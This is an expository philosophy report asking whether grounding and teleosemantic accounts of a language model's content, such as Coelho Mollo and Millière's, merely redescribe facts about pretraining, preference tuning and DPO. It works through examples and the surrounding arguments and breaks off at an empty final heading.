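# Do Philosophical Accounts of What Grounds a Language Model's Content Add Anything to Descriptions of Its Training?

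## How language models are trained, and what a theory of content asks

A large language model is a computer program that engineers train on very large amounts of text to estimate which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people read their output as being about cities, medicines or court cases. Philosophers of mind and language have long wondered what makes a sentence, or a state inside a mind or a machine, about one thing and not another, or about anything at all. They use the word "content" for what a sentence or state is about, or what it represents as true, and several have proposed theories of the facts on which a language model's content depends. Sceptics reply that these theories only rename facts about training that engineers already have. This report calls that reply the redescription objection. Judging it requires knowing what engineers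 do when they train a model and what a theory of content is meant to explain.

### From text to a trained model

Before a model can process a text, software splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes into each vector some information from other vectors in the text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the model link "it" to "class". The network's weights are numerical settings that stay the same from one prompt to the next once training is over, while its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular prompt.

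The final layer yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training needs a measure of how good such a guess was, and the usual one is the loss

L = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens),

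averaged over all the positions in a batch of text. If the text in fact continues with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, about 0.82; if it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. The penalty climbs steeply as the probability nears zero. From the logarithms that Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20*, prints out, a token with a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a token with a probability of 0.01 about 4.61.

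Gradient descent lowers this number. For each weight w, the training software calculates how the loss would change if w rose slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The new value is w − η(∂L/∂w), where η sets the size of the step. Engineers repeat this over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. Nobody has to label the data because, as lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) point out, the correct answer is the word that occurs in the text.

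Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what a model can learn from this simple task. Weights that group roses, dahlias, and peonies together as flowers help it complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", and weights that yield "Virginia Woolf" help it complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". If "The professor said that he" appears often enough in the training text, the model may come to associate professors with men.

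Engineers call this stage pretraining. Its product, the base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, and post-training is meant to change that. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions with suitable responses. This step differs from pretraining only in its text. The next-token loss is the same, as the benchmark paper *OLMo-Detect* (2026) states.

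In preference tuning, human judges compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which might be the more helpful or the more accurate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher predicted scores while its behaviour stays reasonably close to what it was. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and uses the pairs to adjust the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one.

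For some tasks, a fixed rule can replace the judge. A program can compare the last line of an arithmetic solution with the known answer, or run code to see whether it passes its tests. Engineers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used in model development, describes how one part of the system generates attempts and another computes weight updates from them. In practice, developers use all these methods in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released family of models, has separate chapters on a base model (pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts) and on the fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. The measure of success changes from matching whatever people happened to write, to matching a chosen response, to winning a comparison or passing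 a check.

Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that predicting tokens is all a model does just because pretraining minimises prediction error. They call this inference the redescription fallacy, which is different from the redescription objection. The inference fails because it leaves out post-training and because the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. A model trained only to predict text may end up able to translate, and nobody could infer that from the formula for the loss. A theory of content is meant to settle whether the model also ends up with states that are about anything.

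### Vehicle, content and error

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. Whatever state of her brain realises the belief is the vehicle, the physical item that carries a content. The content is that there is a cat. Since the animal is a fox, the content does not fit how things are, so the state misrepresents.

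Such an ordinary mistake is surprisingly hard to explain. On a simple causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. A small fox has just caused Joan's cat-state, so the state's content becomes "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. The theory treats every apparent error this way, by widening the content to include whatever caused the state. Philosophers know this as the disjunction problem, from the work of Jerry Fodor, and many of them hold that a state that cannot misrepresent anything does not represent at all. A theory that rules out error therefore also gets the content wrong.

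In a language model, one candidate for a vehicle is a direction in the activations, which is a fixed weighted sum of the activation numbers whose value varies with the input. A direction might have a high value whenever a text is about Paris. Its value would then correlate with the city, with the word "Paris", and with the habits of people who write about France, and the correlation by itself would not settle which of these, if any, the direction is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace much confusion to this gap between correlation and content. Machine-learning researchers use "representation" for any internal encoding that a model can use, while philosophers also require something that fixes the encoding's content and allows for error. Their main example is the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", according to which large models come to encode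 their data in similar ways because they all approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity between two models' encodings does not reveal what either encoding is about.

A model's sentences raise the same issue, because a prediction can have low loss even when the resulting sentence is wrong in the ordinary sense. If a page in the corpus credits *A Room of One's Own* to Jane Austen, the pretraining loss at that point falls as the model gives more probability to "Jane". "Jane" is then a successful prediction, even though the completed sentence is false about who wrote the book. Anyone who holds that the model's own states are about the book, and not just about text, needs a standard by which those states are mistaken too.

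Explaining why symbols have their meanings is a different task from listing those meanings. The philosopher David Lewis separated the description of a language, which pairs symbols with aspects of the world, from the description of the psychological and social facts that make it the language some population uses, and thought that mixing the two only caused confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) compares the two tasks to an anthropologist's work. The anthropologist might first record a distant community's table manners, much as a semantic theory records meanings, and later ask how any set of manners comes to govern a group. A metasemantics, also called a grounding account, answers the corresponding question about meaning. A researcher who reports that a certain direction means "Paris" has made a semantic claim. A metasemantics would explain why the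 direction has any content at all, and why it has this content rather than, for instance, "the word 'Paris'".

### Two meanings of "grounding"

Metaphysicians use the word "grounding" for the relation between a fact and the more basic facts in virtue of which it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) begins with truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. The picketing, together with some further facts about the drivers and the company, is what the strike consists in, so philosophers call this explanation constitutive. The strike's causes are earlier events, such as the employer's decisions about pay deductions and benefits. Another example in the encyclopedia is closer to this report's subject. On Saul Kripke's view, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because people's present use of the name connects causally, in the right way, with its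 original use.

In artificial intelligence, "grounding" usually has a different sense, a connection between symbols and the world. That usage owes much to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more unfamiliar characters, so the reader never learns what any of them means. A person who already has a first language might just manage it, as codebreakers do. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, and that a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shapes is in the same position. People can interpret its symbols, but then the meaning is parasitic on the meanings in their heads. The symbol grounding problem is how the meaning could instead be intrinsic to the system. Harnad proposed building symbols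 up from the senses, so that "horse" would name a category the system had learned to pick out from the shapes horses project onto its sensors.

Language models compute with vectors. Unlike the shape of a symbol, a vector's position is not arbitrary, because training places words that occur in similar contexts near one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, nonetheless see an analogous problem, because nearness between vectors is only a relation between vectors. They retell a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers each castaway in the other's place. The octopus knows no English and has never linked any signal to a coconut, so its messages seem to have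 only the meaning the castaways read into them. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, similarly holds that ChatGPT lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding that would connect its words to their referents. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue instead that training can supply this connection without sensors or a body.

Part of the dispute comes from the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière find five notions of grounding in the literature:

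- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, as it connects both the name "Paris" and a map of Paris to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to perceptual and motor representations within the same system, such as the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick for "football".
- Relational grounding ties a word to other words, as when a learner gets hold of "bachelor" through "unmarried" and "male".
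- Communicative grounding is the effort that speakers make in conversation to arrive at a shared understanding of what they are talking about.
- Epistemic grounding links expressions to a store of information, as in MYCIN, an early medical program that searched a base of rules and facts to suggest a diagnosis.

Only referential grounding connects representations to things in the world. The other four kinds connect representations to each other, which leaves open how any of them comes to be about something. For example, storing a picture of a dog with the word "dog" helps only if the picture is already about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière make one small exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may be only the inferences they allow.

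AI researchers use "grounding" for a relation between a representation and a thing (referential grounding), while metaphysicians use it for a relation between facts. A grounding account of content involves both, because it states the more basic facts in virtue of which a representation is referentially grounded in what it is about. Such an account could be complete and still leave open whether a model understands anything, a question that Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately set aside.

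### Functions, and a beaver's alarm

Many philosophers look for those more basic facts in the biological notion of function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. According to the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is an effect that explains, through a history of selection, why the trait exists or persists. Hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce, while the noise did not. Since the function depends on what earlier hearts did, a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and is failing to perform it.

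Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content by functions of this sort. It is appealing in light of the problem about Joan and the fox, because it can model error as failure to perform a function, which does not presuppose anyone's intentions or interpretations. Ruth Millikan, one of its founders, often uses the example of a beaver that slaps its tail on the water, which makes other beavers nearby dive for cover. To find the content of the slap, Millikan looks back to the occasions on which diving in response to a slap helped ancestral beavers survive, and so helped preserve the response. She then looks for the circumstance that explains why diving helped, which was danger near that place and at that time. Without danger, a dive only wasted energy. So the slap means that there is danger here and now. If a drifting branch startles a beaver into slapping, the content is still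 danger, and the signal is false. The signal does not have to be very reliable, as long as slaps coincided with danger often enough that diving in response helped beavers survive overall.

These philosophers also appeal to processes other than evolution. Fred Dretske and David Papineau, two other early defenders of such theories, hold that learning within a single lifetime can confer functions. Justin Garson has proposed that items can acquire functions when some persist and others drop out, even if none of them copies itself. This wider idea of selection makes it possible to try the theory on a neural network, which has a history of weight updates but doesn't have ancestors in the way a beaver does.

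## The objection that talk of grounding only renames engineering facts

The redescription objection starts from the fact that engineers can describe a history of weight updates without the words "function", "selection" or "content". As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) briefly explains, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model's internal states are about things in the world if they stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world and a history of selection has given them the function of carrying that information. An engineer may take this as a roundabout way of saying that people who had seen Paris, for example, wrote some of the training text, and that gradient descent then lowered the loss on it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* raises a related worry, that reference starts to look like a mere line from an output back through the training data to some person's use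 of a word, and from there to an object.

At full strength, the objection goes like this:

1. Engineers can describe how a model came to be the way it is: the data, the objective, each weight update, and how people produced the data and the labels. Given the weights and a prompt, arithmetic then fixes the probability of every possible next token.
2. Every fact that a grounding account offers as the basis of a state's content already belongs to that description.
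3. A fact in new words is the same fact, and explains only what it explained before.
4. If the account adds something, namely that the state is therefore about Paris, the addition does no work. The arithmetic would go the same way without it, and nobody could have used it to predict what the model would do.

Conclusion: a grounding account restates facts about training in other words and explains nothing more.

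Whether premise 2 is true depends on how much a description of training includes. A narrow training description covers the data, the objective, the optimiser and the weight updates. A broad one also covers how the data and labels came about, including what their authors were responding to. The table lists the main terms in grounding accounts, the facts they seem to rename, and the description in which each fact appears.

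| Term in a grounding account | Engineering fact it seems to rename | Where the fact appears |
|---|---|---|
| Causal link to the world | People who had observed things wrote the corpus | Broad description only |
| Selection history | Gradient descent changed the weights so as to lower the loss | Both |
| World-involving function | People labelled answers for accuracy, and training favoured the accurate ones | The labels appear in both; what people checked them against appears only in the broad one |
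| Relational grounding | Co-occurrence in the text shapes the vectors | Both |
| Inherited reference | The model copied people's use of words | The copying appears in both; what people used the words for appears only in the broad one |

Premise 2 fails against the narrow description. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that, crawling over sand, happens to trace what looks like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and Putnam denies that the line is in itself a picture of anyone. Suppose some random process likewise produced a letter-for-letter copy of a real travel guide to Paris. A model trained on it would go through the same weight updates as a model trained on the real guide, if both had the same starting weights and settings, so the narrow descriptions of the two would match. But on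 any account that requires a causal link to the city, only the model trained on the real guide could have states about Paris. Such an account distinguishes two cases that the narrow description doesn't, so it can't be a restatement of that description. A sceptic might find the verdict absurd, but that would be a reason to call the account false rather than empty.

The broad description distinguishes the two guides, because it records that somebody walked around Paris and wrote the real one, and that nobody wrote the other. It now includes every fact the account relies on, which makes the objection much stronger. But engineers rarely know who wrote a given web page or whether the author had visited the place, so the sceptic is no longer relying on facts "engineers already have", but on facts somebody could in principle collect. The broad description also makes some claims about content, since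 a report that labellers judged an answer accurate already treats the answer as being about something, at least for the labellers. These are not claims about the *model's* content, though, and the objection only needs to avoid those. A defender who answers only the objection based on the narrow description has therefore achieved little.

### Restatement, idleness and hindsight

Premise 3 covers the case where the grounding account contains the same facts as the training description, and premise 4 covers the case where it contains a further fact. A sceptic can present them as a dilemma, but each needs its own reply. Premise 4 also conflates a point about explanation with a point about prediction, so there are three versions of the objection.

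On the restatement version of the objection, "this state has the function of tracking Paris" means only that gradient descent kept the state because it lowered the loss on text by people who had dealings with Paris. The two sentences would express the same fact in different terms, just as a temperature can be given in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

According to the idleness version of the objection, the state really is about Paris, but this further fact explains as little about how the model runs as a part's serial number explains about how an engine runs.

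Critics who raise the hindsight version of the objection say that philosophers apply their account only after they have seen what the model does. Philosophers credit the model with states about Paris if it answers questions about Paris well, but they can also do so if it answers badly, by calling the bad answers misrepresentation. Philosophers require any theory of content to allow for error, but these critics are suspicious of that allowance because an account that fits both good and bad answers doesn't predict which the model will give.

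One clear counterexample would refute the restatement version. The idleness version is harder to settle, because settling it means examining everything that content might explain. The hindsight version is partly a complaint about how people have used the accounts so far, and it could stop applying if they used them better.

### Older doubts about content

The idleness version is much older than language models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, Stephen Stich (in 1983) and Hartry Field (in 2001) granted that mental states have content but asked what scientific psychology gains by mentioning it. On Stich's syntactic theory of mind, mental states are relations to internal sentences, and psychologists should classify those sentences by form alone. If the mind computes by manipulating symbols according to their form, the form seems enough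 to explain what it does next.

Schweizer's *Cognitive Computation sans Representation* describes a machine that manipulates the symbols 0 and 1. If 0 stands for false and 1 for true, the machine computes "or", so it outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0. If 0 stands for true and 1 for false, the same machine following the same rules computes "and". Schweizer concludes that content is at most a gloss that theorists project from outside. The same reasoning seems to apply to a language model, which multiplies the same numbers whether or not "Paris" refers to anything. But the example shows only that a machine's rules don't fix an interpretation. Its history or surroundings might fix one, and most grounding accounts of language models appeal to these. That still leaves open whether content explains anything once it is fixed.

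The philosopher Frances Egan (1989) replied to Stich that theories which mention content readily explain a large class of regularities in behaviour that purely syntactic theories seem unable to explain. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) takes an example from Nicholas Shea that shows what such a regularity might be. A squirrel gets to a bird feeder under many different conditions. An explanation in terms of nerves and muscles will differ greatly from one set of conditions to the next, but an explanation that mentions the squirrel's goal and its representation of the surrounding space covers them all.

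In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey raises a different problem, which he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who posits a representation must explain how the physical state *serves* as one in the system. A theory of content does not meet the challenge, because it explains why a representation has the content it has and assumes that the state is a representation. Ramsey argues that many states which neuroscientists and neural-network researchers call representations only act as relay circuits, responding to a stimulus and passing an effect along, and that we could stop talking about their content without losing any explanation. On Sprevak's summary of the claim in a review of the book, cognitive science could then continue in much the same way. Ramsey does accept that some symbols in classical computer models of the mind are representations, because they form part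 of a simulation of a domain and stand in for parts of that domain.

A direction in a model's activations might have a high value when the text concerns Paris and make "Seine" a more likely next word. Such a direction could easily be a relay in Ramsey's sense. Calling it a representation proves little, because the term is used loosely, as Landau and Keren describe. On the most permissive usage that Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Use and usability*, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so your heart rate represents your excitement. If a grounding account required only that a state carry information, the sceptic would be right that the account had only renamed a correlation.

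Philosophers have tried to set a higher bar. For Yetman, it is enough for a state R to represent a feature z that four conditions hold:

- R carries information about z. In symbols, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) is greater than zero, where H(R) is the average surprise in learning R's value and H(R | z) is the surprise that remains for someone who knows z.
- The system can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables behaviour towards z that holds up under small changes in conditions.
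- R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. A driver's behaviour depends on the information about the streets, not the ink, so the map represents the streets. Ward (2026) similarly argues that the content of a state that directs action is useful for explanation when the state can help bring about an outcome through different kinds of behaviour.

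These conditions could answer Ramsey, but they don't answer the redescription objection. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text, which is the question a grounding account is supposed to answer. A defender of such an account needs to show both that a state functions as a representation and why its content is Paris.

### Content as a gloss

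Despite the earlier criticism of Stich, Egan also makes the most developed case for the idleness version. *How to Think about Mental Content* divides a computational explanation into the theory proper and an "intentional gloss". In its main example, from David Marr's work on vision, an early stage of the visual system takes in light intensities at points in an image and computes how fast they change across it. This stage would compute the same mathematical function in an ear, or in a world where light behaved differently. To explain how the computation helps an animal see, the theorist adds facts about the normal environment, for example that sharp changes appearing at several scales usually mark a physical boundary. Egan holds that the mathematics and these facts are together enough to explain the animal's success, and that "this brain state represents an edge" belongs to the gloss.

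The gloss connects the mathematics to the ability that researchers set out to explain, and it lets them distinguish the mechanism's accurate runs from its mistakes. But on Egan's view, no natural relation picks out one correct content. For example, a frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually flies and therefore food. According to Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), whether researchers assign the frog's internal state the content "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing" depends on whether they want to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how its prey-catching mechanism works. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan describes this position as realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content.

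The view applies to language models with little adjustment. The weights and activations provide the mathematics. The broad description of training takes the place of the facts about the environment, since it explains why good predictions of text are so often true sentences about cities. "This direction is about Paris" would then be a gloss that helps readers but isn't part of the theory.

But a sceptic who borrows this argument has to give up the restatement version of the objection. If the same facts about frogs and flies are compatible with three contents, naming one of them does more than repeat the facts. Egan's view is also more radical than the redescription objection in one respect, since the sceptic thinks grounding accounts give an old answer to what fixes content, while Egan thinks there is no content-fixing relation for them to find.

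A commenter on the 2026 piece asked how researchers could pick out the relevant correlations between a state and its environment without already having some interpretation of what the state tracks. Egan granted that researchers use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but denied that the explanation must use it too. The exchange bears on the broad training description because indefinitely many facts lie behind a web page, including what its author had for breakfast and which server stored the file. The sceptic's list includes the author's visit to Paris but not the breakfast, and it's hard to see what guided that choice except an idea of what the page is about. This makes it less plausible that the broad description is what engineers would write down if nobody had mentioned content. It doesn't refute Egan, who can say that the idea only helps to choose the facts.

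### Superfluity arguments about language models

Grzankowski and colleagues examine superfluity arguments, which are closely related to the redescription objection but target claims that language models have minds. Someone making a superfluity argument takes behaviour that looks like evidence of a mental state, explains it by the model's causal history or workings, and concludes that there is no need to posit the mental state. The explanation can be based on training, for example that a model reports experiences because its training text was full of such reports. It can also be mechanistic or functional, for example that a model which seems to assert things is only predicting tokens, so there is no need to attribute beliefs to it.

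Superfluity arguments differ from exclusion arguments, in which the model's history or make-up rules the mental state out. Bender and Koller's octopus argument is an exclusion argument. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially a speaker's intention to communicate. Anyone who infers that a model's words mean nothing because its training lacked that relation relies on a theory of what meaning depends on, which is a grounding account. So a sceptic can't consistently dismiss all such accounts as empty and also use a model's history to show that it has no content.

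For a superfluity argument to work, Grzankowski and colleagues require it to pass two tests:

- Competition: accepting the deflationary explanation requires rejecting the mentalistic one.
- Better Explanation: the deflationary explanation is the better of the two, for example because it posits less.

They think many arguments fail the Competition test. Most people accept that a human action can have both a neural and a psychological explanation, so someone who sees a conflict only for language models needs to say why. Training on token prediction does not compete with reasoning either, since predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a task in logic. They allow that reports of conscious experience may be different, because training on such reports plausibly explains the model's own reports completely, and so competes with any explanation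 that appeals to real experience.

In reply to the Better Explanation test, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that simplicity decides between two explanations only when other things are equal. "Trained to predict tokens" fits whatever a model does. If a model passes a Sally-Anne task, which tests whether someone can keep track of another person's false belief, the hypothesis that it has a theory of mind predicts success on other tasks that involve people's mental states. Some critics predict that the model will fail when the wording changes slightly, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this prediction comes from a hypothesis about superficial pattern matching. Next-token training is compatible with both hypotheses.

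A defender of content can also use the point about Competition. A grounding account doesn't compete with the training description, because it cites training facts as the things on which content depends. The comparison with reports of experience therefore breaks down. Someone can imagine the same training producing the same reports with no experience behind them, but if being about Paris *consists in* having a certain history, any state with that history must be about Paris. Yet this close connection also makes the restatement version of the objection tempting. Its supporters claim that the grounding account merely repeats the training description, and showing that the two are compatible doesn't answer that claim.

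The point about prediction applies only in part. It turns the charge of explaining everything in hindsight against the deflationary explanation. This works against the slogan "it just predicts tokens", but less well against a detailed description of the data. Somebody who knows how often "The professor said that he" occurs in a corpus can predict something about a model's associations without mentioning content, and a defender of content has to make better predictions than that person.

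Philosophers credit a model with a theory of mind to explain its behaviour, but they offer a grounding account to explain why a state has the content it has. A superfluity argument can succeed completely for the behaviour without addressing that second question. The defence of mentality in Grzankowski and colleagues depends on an answer to it. The undemanding notion of belief they recommend, adapted from Jerry Fodor, requires an internal state with a certain content and the right causal role, but they don't say what would give the state that content.

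### What a reply would have to show

To defeat the restatement version, a defender needs a claim that does more than reword the broad training description. The most promising one concerns which training facts matter. The description includes both the order of the batches and the author's trip to Paris, and it doesn't rank them. On a grounding account, content depends on only a few of these facts. Rival accounts disagree about which ones, so at least some of the accounts are wrong, and a mere change of vocabulary could not be wrong in that way.

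The charge that claims about content are idle is harder to answer, because a claim can be new and still explain nothing. One reply is to find something about models' behaviour that content explains and the broad description either leaves out or explains only case by case. This reply usually appeals to multiple realisability, the idea that different mechanisms can have the same content. The other reply is that behaviour is not the only thing worth explaining, and that the question of why a state is about Paris rather than the word "Paris" has its own answer. To meet Egan's challenge, this second reply needs an argument that the answer stays the same when the researcher's interests change.

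To answer the hindsight version of the objection, a defender would have to say, before an experiment on a model's internal states, what a state is about and what would count as an error, and then predict the result better than someone who had only the training description. Even that might not vindicate a grounding account, because two philosophers who agree that a direction in the model's activations is about Paris, but disagree about why, will make the same predictions about the model. The result would support a particular account only if someone had used that account to work out the content from the facts about training, before looking at what the model does.

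## How a function-based account gets from training to content

Coelho Mollo and Millière have the most developed account of how a language model's states could be about the world. They posted a first version in April 2023, revised it in 2025, partly to answer critics, and published it in February 2026. As already mentioned, they require that a state have a causal and informational link to the thing it is about and a history of selection for carrying that information. They also require that the system use the state because of the information it carries.

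Suppose people ask a model which river runs through Paris, and researchers have found an internal state, S, that makes "the Seine" the likely answer. A function-based account goes from the model's training to a claim about what S represents in four steps, each of which combines engineering and philosophy differently.

### From a web page to a standard of correctness

The first step is the causal link between the river and the corpus. A broad description of training could record that people who saw the river, or heard about it from others, wrote sentences that ended up in the corpus. Coelho Mollo and Millière add the claim that a link through other people's words is enough for reference. Their example is enriched uranium. Most people have never been near any, but their thoughts and statements about it still refer to it because they learned the word from a community that includes people who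 have dealt with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model extends this causal chain.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that whether a state has a meaning is a separate question from how it came to have one. This is their reply to the worry that all the meaning lies with the people at the other end of the chain. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, is more sceptical about the account as a whole but agrees that indirect links of this kind are not unusual. There is still a difference of degree, because people learn some of their words by direct contact with things, while a model trained only on text learns none that way. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this is a substantial contrast with the biological case. They also regard causal links as the easy part of the account to satisfy, because there are so many of them.

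The next step is to show that the model uses the state, which is almost entirely an engineering task. Researchers often look for information in a model by training a probe, a small classifier that reads some feature off the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a probe might derive a fact that the model never uses. Researchers can check whether the model uses a state by editing it. For example, after "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers edit the state that seems to mark "these" as plural, and "apple" becomes more likely, then the model was using that state. They could also give S the value it has when the prompt is about Lyon and see whether the answer changes to "the Rhône". Such a test can show that S affects the answer, but not what S is about, because a state that marks a plural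 could be about several apples or about the form of a word, and the edit would have the same effect either way.

The account goes furthest beyond the engineering in what it claims about selection. The weights that produce S persisted because they helped to lower the loss, and the narrow training description already covers that. Goldstein and Levinstein add fairly little to it when they propose that a set of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. Coelho Mollo and Millière need the stronger claim that S persisted *because it carries information about the river*. They draw an analogy with cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. On the theories they draw on, these cells have the function of detecting edges because evolution kept them for their relation to actual edges. Applying this to a model assumes that gradient descent counts as selection, which is disputed.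 It also requires that a system whose immediate job is to predict tokens can have a further function that involves the world.

If S has the function of carrying information about which river runs through Paris, S can fail to perform that function. It misrepresents if it leads the model to answer "the Loire", just as an edge-detecting cortical cell misrepresents when it fires and there is no edge. An engineer's training records don't contain this standard of correctness, since a false sentence can have a low loss or be preferred in a comparison. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model that sometimes hallucinates can still have states about the world, as long as training selected those states for carrying information about it.

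They discuss two stages of training that could give a state such a function. They put most weight on preference tuning and are more tentative about pretraining. There are far more ways to write about a fact than there are facts, so a network in pretraining may predict text more efficiently by tracking what the text is about than by memorising strings of words. They expect this only in limited domains, and their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. They also suggest that a prompt can set a task with a standard of correctness outside language, as when a user gives a few colour words with their red-green-blue values and asks for the values of "cyan".

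### Preference tuning, with the loss written out

Coelho Mollo and Millière keep their example simple on purpose. Engineers start with a model that already follows instructions. Judges compare pairs of answers and consider only which answer contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. The engineers then tune the model by direct preference optimisation, the method that works from the pairs without a reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

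L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy that the engineers made before tuning. Each inner logarithm measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since then. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The engineers choose the constant β, which affects how far tuning moves the model from the frozen copy.

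In one example, the prompt is "Which river runs through Paris?", the judge prefers "the Seine" to "the Loire", and β is 0.1. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. After some updates, "the Seine" is about 7.4 times as likely as before (a log-ratio of 2) and "the Loire" is about a twentieth as likely (a log-ratio of −3). The difference of 5 gives a loss of −ln σ(0.5), or 0.474. The slope of the loss also flattens from 0.050 per unit of difference to 0.038, so this pair now has less influence on the weights.

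The formula contains some probabilities, a constant and a record of which answer the judge preferred, but nothing about rivers. If the judge had wrongly preferred "the Loire", engineers would have used the same formula with the two answers swapped, and the loss would still have fallen from 0.693 to 0.474 as the model came to favour the wrong river. During tuning, the geography of Paris can affect the model only through the judge's choice. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this is enough, because the judge preferred "the Seine" on the grounds that it is the river in Paris, so tuning selected the states behind that answer for tracking how things are.

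Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model's words are about things, since it is a relatively marginal procedure and not what makes today's models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond that impressiveness is irrelevant to whether a system has states with content. Many simple organisms have such states, and a complex system could produce impressive output without them. The two also noted in a 2026 summary of their paper that post-training has become less marginal since 2023.

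Their reply seems right about impressiveness, but Grindrod also asks for functions directed at *particular* things in the world, which are harder to supply. S probably formed during pretraining. The judges may never have seen a question about Paris, and a general preference for true answers does not obviously give S a function that concerns the Seine. A defender could say that tuning selected a general mechanism for retrieving facts, and that S inherits its function from that mechanism. Without this claim, the defender has to rely on the argument from pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit the argument from post-training to domains where the judges emphasised factual accuracy.

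### Two groups of judges

Suppose two teams tune copies of one model on the same pairs of answers. One team hires truth judges, who look things up and pick the more accurate answer. The other hires persuasion judges, who look nothing up and pick the answer more likely to convince a stranger. The two groups make the same choice on every pair. If the teams also use the same settings and order of examples, every loss and update will match, and the two models will end up with identical weights. Does S have the same content in both?

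It does if selection can depend only on what reaches the weights, because only the preferences reached them and the preferences were the same. But then S could have only the content that preferences alone can support, perhaps no more than "this is the answer that wins".

Coelho Mollo and Millière seem committed to a different conclusion. They tie a state's function to the norm the judges apply, and only the truth judges applied a norm of factual accuracy. They also accept that models with the same weights can differ in content if their histories differ. As with the real and random travel guides, only the broad training description distinguishes the two histories, because it includes the judges' instructions and the atlas the truth judges consulted.

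But the norm for an answer differs from the content of the state that produces it. A geography teacher and someone who sells boat trips may use the belief that the Seine runs through Paris for different purposes, but its content is the same. If the persuasion judges found "the Seine" convincing because they had been to Paris or seen it on a map, then the river is part of the explanation for why that answer won, and S could be about the river in both models. The river would play no part in the explanation if the judges just liked the sound of the word. So to determine what S is about, someone applying the account would need to know why the persuasive answers were the true ones, as well as what the judges were instructed to do.

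A defender might point out that the two groups of judges would have disagreed if they had been given a clumsy truth and a fluent falsehood. That is a real difference between the groups, but a selected-effects function depends on what happened, and neither group ever saw such a pair. The defender would need to explain how a choice that nobody made could affect what S is about, or else find the relevant difference in the causes of the choices that the judges did make.

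This case makes it harder to claim that the account just rewords the broad description, because two people could agree on every fact in that description and still disagree about whether the contents differ. But the sceptic can fairly respond that an account that doesn't settle this disagreement hasn't yet explained what S is about.

### Facts, approval or text

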